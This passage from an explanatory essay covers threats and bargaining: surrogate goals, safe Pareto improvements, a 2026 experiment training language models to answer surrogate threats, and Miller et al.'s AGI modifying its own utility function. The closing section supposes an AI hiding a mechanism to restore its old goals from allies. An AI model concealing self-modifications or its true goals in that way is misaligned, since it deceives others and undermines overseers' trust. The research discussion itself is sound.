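The parties can also limit the damage without any authority by refusing excessive demands only some of the time. Suppose you think half of 100 units is fair and the other side demands 60. If you always refuse, you both get nothing. If you accept 80% of the time, you average 32 and the other side averages 48, so it gains nothing by demanding more than the 50 you consider fair. You both lose much less than you would in a war. But this works only if you settled on a fair share before you heard the demand. An opponent that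 knows this has a reason to influence your idea of fairness, or to decide as early as it can that its own fair share is large.

Kokotajlo thinks updateless decision theory makes the race worse. It might seem to remove the race, since an agent that follows the policy that was best in advance doesn't back down merely because it learns of someone else's commitment. But becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible, and none of them can work out all the consequences first. An agent that did it too soon would be stuck with the judgement it had at the time. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

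### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky had suggested that rational agents would respond to offers but not to threats. Agents who all followed that rule could trade without fear of blackmail, provided they agreed on which proposals were threats. Nesov's post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that we distinguish threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a default, usually what would happen if the other party did nothing. In a trade, the options are better than the default, while in blackmail both of the victim's options are worse for her. The baron's demand leaves the countess with −10 or −100, and she would have had 0 if he had never approached her.

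For Nesov, the difficulty is that the default is no longer available once the baron has made his demand. She can then only choose between two results, one of which is better for her, as in any purchase. If we look only at those results, the baron could call his silence a gift worth 100. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is our name for the cases in which we feel we shouldn't cooperate, through a process we don't understand, rather than a simple property of a decision problem. If so, someone who follows the advice to refuse blackmail must still rely mostly on intuition to recognize it.

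Commenters on the post proposed several other baselines. Doing nothing seems to be the wrong baseline when a man demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, because we expect him to save the child anyway. That suggests using what the other party ought to do, but people disagree about that too. When firefighters strike, for example, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public. Another commenter suggested asking whether you want to be the person approached, since you would like a trader to choose you and a blackmailer to choose somebody else.

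Defining blackmail by the threatener's motives is no easier. Under one such definition, the baron blackmails the countess if he does something that would be a loss to him unless it made her pay, and that she would rather he couldn't do. Suppose she owns one of a pair of vases and would pay up to 60 for the other. The baron has no interest in vases, but he buys it for 20 before she can, to sell it to her for 50. The purchase is a loss to him unless she pays, and she wishes he hadn't made it, so he counts as a blackmailer. He may also bind himself to accept nothing below 55, as Schelling's house buyer bound himself to a price. If she refuses on principle, she gives up a vase that she would have been better off buying even at 55. If the test is instead whether she wants him to approach her, the result depends on when we apply it, because she wants him to only after he has bought the vase.

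Perhaps the most promising baseline in the comments is what the other party would do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives. A calm baron would then stay silent, so his demand is a threat, while a shopkeeper would keep his goods, so his price is an offer. But as the commenter who proposed this baseline noticed, it gives people a reason to make themselves sadistic so that their threats will look like offers. Suppose the baron comes to enjoy exposing people so much that it is worth 105 to him. He would now expose the countess even if she couldn't pay, for a net gain of 5, so by this test he is offering to sell her his silence for 10.

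The commenter answered that he wouldn't have changed himself unless he had expected her to respond. That makes the baseline depend on how he came to be sadistic, which she may be unable to find out. In this case, though, his change also undermines his offer of silence. Once she has paid, he ends up with 10 if he stays silent and 15 if he exposes her, so she has every reason to believe that he will expose her whether or not she pays.

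## 2017 to 2026: changing one's goals so that threats do less damage

The countess can also change what she wants. She could come to care about something that has never mattered to her, hoping that the baron will threaten that instead of her reputation. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), called this a surrogate goal. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, changing her utility function from U to U + V, where V is a heavy penalty for the sphere. Baumann hoped that Bob would then threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay him, but if she refused and he carried out the threat, she would survive.

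The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and notes that Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar. Baumann thought people would find it hard to change their goals this way on purpose, and expected the idea to be more useful for AI systems. He gave one possible human example, which he called debatable: anger at flag burning might be a surrogate for caring about the country's actual success.

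### A threat to burn a barn

Suppose the baron owns a barn that is worth 100 to him and nothing to the countess. She changes herself so that she would mind its burning as much as she would mind exposure. He can now demand 10 and threaten to burn his own barn. Suppose she refuses 5% of demands, perhaps because she sometimes wrongly thinks he is bluffing, and he always carries out his threat when she refuses. The table shows her results, measured by her original values.

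| What he threatens | She pays | She refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) | (4.5, −14.5) |
| Burning his barn | (10, −10) | (−100, 0) | (4.5, −9.5) |

The baron does equally well either way, and she saves 5 on average. She still pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal does not stop the extortion. Because he is indifferent, he might keep threatening exposure. If the barn were worth 99 to him, he would average 4.55 by threatening to burn it and would have a reason to switch.

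She must be as ready to pay for the barn as for her reputation. Once he has made the demand, her old self would rather keep the 10 and let the barn burn. If he expects her to refuse, he will threaten exposure instead. So she has to bind herself to pay for something she never valued.

Burning the barn has to cost the baron about as much as exposing the countess would. Baumann wanted the change to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. If the barn is worth 100, threatening to burn it stops being profitable when one countess in eleven refuses, which is also the limit for exposure. If the barn is worth 20, the limit is one in three. So if one countess in five refuses, a baron who would have left a countess alone will threaten her once she starts to care about the cheaper barn. If she picks a barn worth 500, he will keep threatening exposure. Baumann also feared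 that threateners might punish a change that cost them money by attacking what the victim had originally cared about.

The countess may not know how much the baron would lose by exposing her. Baumann discusses this obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). If the barn is worth 100, a baron who would lose only 60 by exposing her still prefers to threaten exposure. A baron who would lose 150 prefers to threaten the barn, and may do so when he otherwise wouldn't have threatened her at all.

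The new goal should also not change how the agent behaves when no one is making threats. A countess who hated all barn fires might spend her fortune on fire engines. Spheres like Alice's are so rare that she can ignore them until someone threatens to make one. She could also object to spheres only when they result from a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to tell threats from offers. The new goal must also be separate from the old one. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could attack both goals with a single death threat. Even with the sphere, he might threaten both goals to put more pressure on her, so Baumann suggested a penalty that grows with the sphere's size, which would let Bob raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

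Bob has to believe that Alice has changed, but after the change she has a reason to hide it, because people who learn of it may threaten the sphere. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier for Alice to announce the change before making it. Alice will also be tempted to remove the new goal, or to protect the sphere with another surrogate. Yudkowsky concluded that the idea fails because of this temptation. Baumann replied that Alice could make herself care about keeping her new goals, although this might prevent changes that she later had good reason to make. An agent that follows updateless decision theory could take threats against the sphere seriously without altering its goals, if that is the best policy.

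### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalized the idea. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties play that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have played without it.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send an army to claim the desert, or yield it and use the army only for defence. If both commissions send armies to claim it, a devastating war follows. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will decide, so they can't tell whether a proposed compromise would be an improvement.

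Instead, the parliaments tell their commissions not to raise armies. Each commission may either send its leader alone to claim the desert or stay away, and it must treat two rival claims as if they meant war. The commissions face the same pattern of payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, their leaders now make rival claims, which harms neither country. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Otherwise, its commission sends the army.

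Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives reach in game G. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player with certainty, where u measures the outcome by the players' original goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated option, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the other representatives do, so removing such options doesn't change the outcome. The second is that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also states this second assumption formally. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched so that each player's payoffs in one game equal his payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

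*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers each choose to dare or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
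| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each player's incentives stay the same. The players first bind themselves to real actions and payments for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", then each writes one of those words on paper. For instance, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes completely, which would give (8, 0) without a payment. The first then pays the second 3, making the final payoffs (5, 3).

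Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average. A player who is confident that he will dare and the other will swerve expects 5, so he rejects the coin toss, but he can accept the new game while keeping that belief. A person might dare more readily when the payoff from a crash is −2 instead of −9, but a player who maximizes expected utility would not, because the new game halves every difference between his payoffs.

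In some games only one player has to change, as the countess does when she adopts a surrogate goal. A player who can change herself in this way could instead commit to whatever suits her best, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that others may retaliate against commitments that leave them worse off, much as people reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

### Why a threatener might not go along

The baron may still not want to accept a change that benefits both parties once both have adopted it. He may worry that the countess will bargain harder when all she can lose by refusing is his barn. If she refused 15% of demands instead of 5%, he would lose 6.5 on average instead of gaining 4.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

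The agenda considers two safeguards. "Participation independence" requires the countess to make the same demands as if the blackmailer had not gone along with the change in her goals. "Foreknowledge independence" requires her to make the same demands as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. If she resolves to refuse more often because she expects him to threaten only the barn, and keeps to this even if he threatens exposure, she satisfies the first safeguard but not the second. The center hasn't settled whether the second is necessary.

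Timing may therefore matter. If she adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to resist, she makes that decision while minding the loss of the barn as much as exposure. If she decides first, knowing that only a barn will burn, she has little to lose by being stubborn. The baron may also doubt that she has really changed. She can compensate him for that risk by treating a threat to the barn that would cost him 95 like a threat of exposure that would cost him 100.

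Oesterheld has pointed out that these changes improve on some default way of playing but may not beat every alternative. The countess averages −9.5 with the surrogate goal, but she would get 0 if the baron knew she would always refuse. The comparison with her old behaviour therefore doesn't show that she should prefer the surrogate goal to refusal.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes a more general approach, which doesn't depend on a particular default. Each party keeps its own strategy but adds an instruction to renegotiate if the strategies clash. In the center's illustration, one AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight without doomsday devices if both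 have proposed doing so. Under certain assumptions, each party prefers to take part, and a special form of renegotiation leaves no party worse off than if it had fully conceded. Among other things, the parties must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and must not expect those who decline to renegotiate to punish those who accept.

The parties may also favour different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements more common and larger, but also tended to make it harder to choose among them, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

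### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. The surrogate goal was to stop a threatener from burning money. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

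The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. The model decides whether to give in. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote prompts to correct both tendencies, so they partly created the behaviour that the surrogate goal had to preserve.

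They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** instructions that explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** one prompt to detect a surrogate threat, a second to translate it into the ordinary threat, and a third to answer the translation.
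- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the second step.

The three prompts run in separate contexts, so the model that answers does not receive the surrogate threat as input. If it did, it might give in less often because the input would show that no real harm could follow.

The main measure was the average over scenarios of (p′ − p)², where p is the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat and p′ is the altered model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. If p is 60% and p′ is 50%, the scenario scores 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 20 responses per scenario and corrected for sampling error, which is why some estimates of the measure were slightly negative.

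Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the fine-tuning results cover only GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused so many translations that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The methods differed more in their side effects. In 1,216 scenarios, the model could act to prevent money from burning but faced no surrogate threat, so the methods should not have changed its behaviour.

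| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no such effect. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

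No threatener took part in these experiments. They show that a model can treat two kinds of threat almost alike, but they provide no evidence that an opponent would believe this or choose the harmless threat. Each scenario also had an obvious harmless equivalent and only two possible responses. If the restaurant owner could answer rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be unclear how he should respond to a threat to burn money.

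### Giving oneself a taste for refusal

A surrogate goal should leave the countess as likely to pay as before. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider more direct changes. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make itself hate breaking its word, so that others believe its threats, or hate giving in, so that blackmailers leave it alone. They expect it to make such changes if it believes they will serve its old goals better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can observe its goals at least in part.

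An agent that hates giving in to blackmail still has to tell threats from offers. Miller and colleagues imagine two parties who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one has made itself unwilling to take less than $80, its demand seems close to blackmail. They ask how to distinguish this demand from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AGI may also want to remain willing to bribe some enemies to become allies.

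The surrogate goal avoids part of this problem. The countess doesn't have to decide whether a demand is unjust, because she responds to it as she would have anyway. She only has to recognize a threat against the barn and work out which ordinary threat it replaces.

Miller and colleagues also describe an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips, so enemies who want to hurt it make green ones, which increases the total number of paperclips. Baumann had suggested a similar variant, in which carrying out the threat would serve the agent's original goals, but he thought it particularly brittle.

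### Whether the earlier agent would accept the change

Suppose the countess could give herself a surrogate goal or a dislike of paying that counts for more than 90 to her, so that she always refuses. The table shows her average result, measured by her original values. A countess who hasn't acquired that dislike still refuses 5% of the time.

| Countess | Baron recognizes the change in time | Baron doesn't |
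|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Surrogate goal | −9.5 | −14.5 |
| Dislike of paying | 0 | −100 |

If he is equally likely to recognize either change, the dislike of paying is better for her only if that likelihood is above 90%. The surrogate goal never leaves her worse off in this example, so she can accept it without estimating the likelihood, provided the barn she chooses doesn't attract new threats.

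The old countess, by her original values, would object to her altered self paying 10 to save a barn. But the old countess would have been just as likely to pay 10 if the threat had been exposure, so she can regard her altered self as bargaining for her the way she would have. A countess who always refuses bargains differently, and the old countess would accept her as a representative only if she expected refusal to deter enough threats.

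The question of identity hardly arises for language models that use the three-step method. They acquire a new policy for surrogate threats, but their values and way of deciding stay the same, and only the description of the threat changes before they answer it.

An agent that changes its goals repeatedly may end up with a successor that its original self would reject. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that allies itself with a thumbtack maximizer, each agreeing to value both products equally. A powerful third agent then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Suppose war would leave them with 4 of each, while agreement would produce 20 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half weight on each product, agreement is worth 10 and war 4, so the former paperclip maximizer agrees. Its original self would have refused, because it valued only paperclips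 and would have compared 0 from agreement with 4 from war.

The agent could have prevented this by binding itself, at the first change, to reject any later change that was worse by its original goals. But an ally might trust it less if its old goals still had that much control. It might instead hide a mechanism that would restore those goals later. Miller and colleagues expect its altered self to search for such a mechanism and guard against it, because by then it would prefer the new goals. Other agents would worry about the mechanism too. If the countess's dislike of paying will vanish next week, the baron can wait until then to threaten her.
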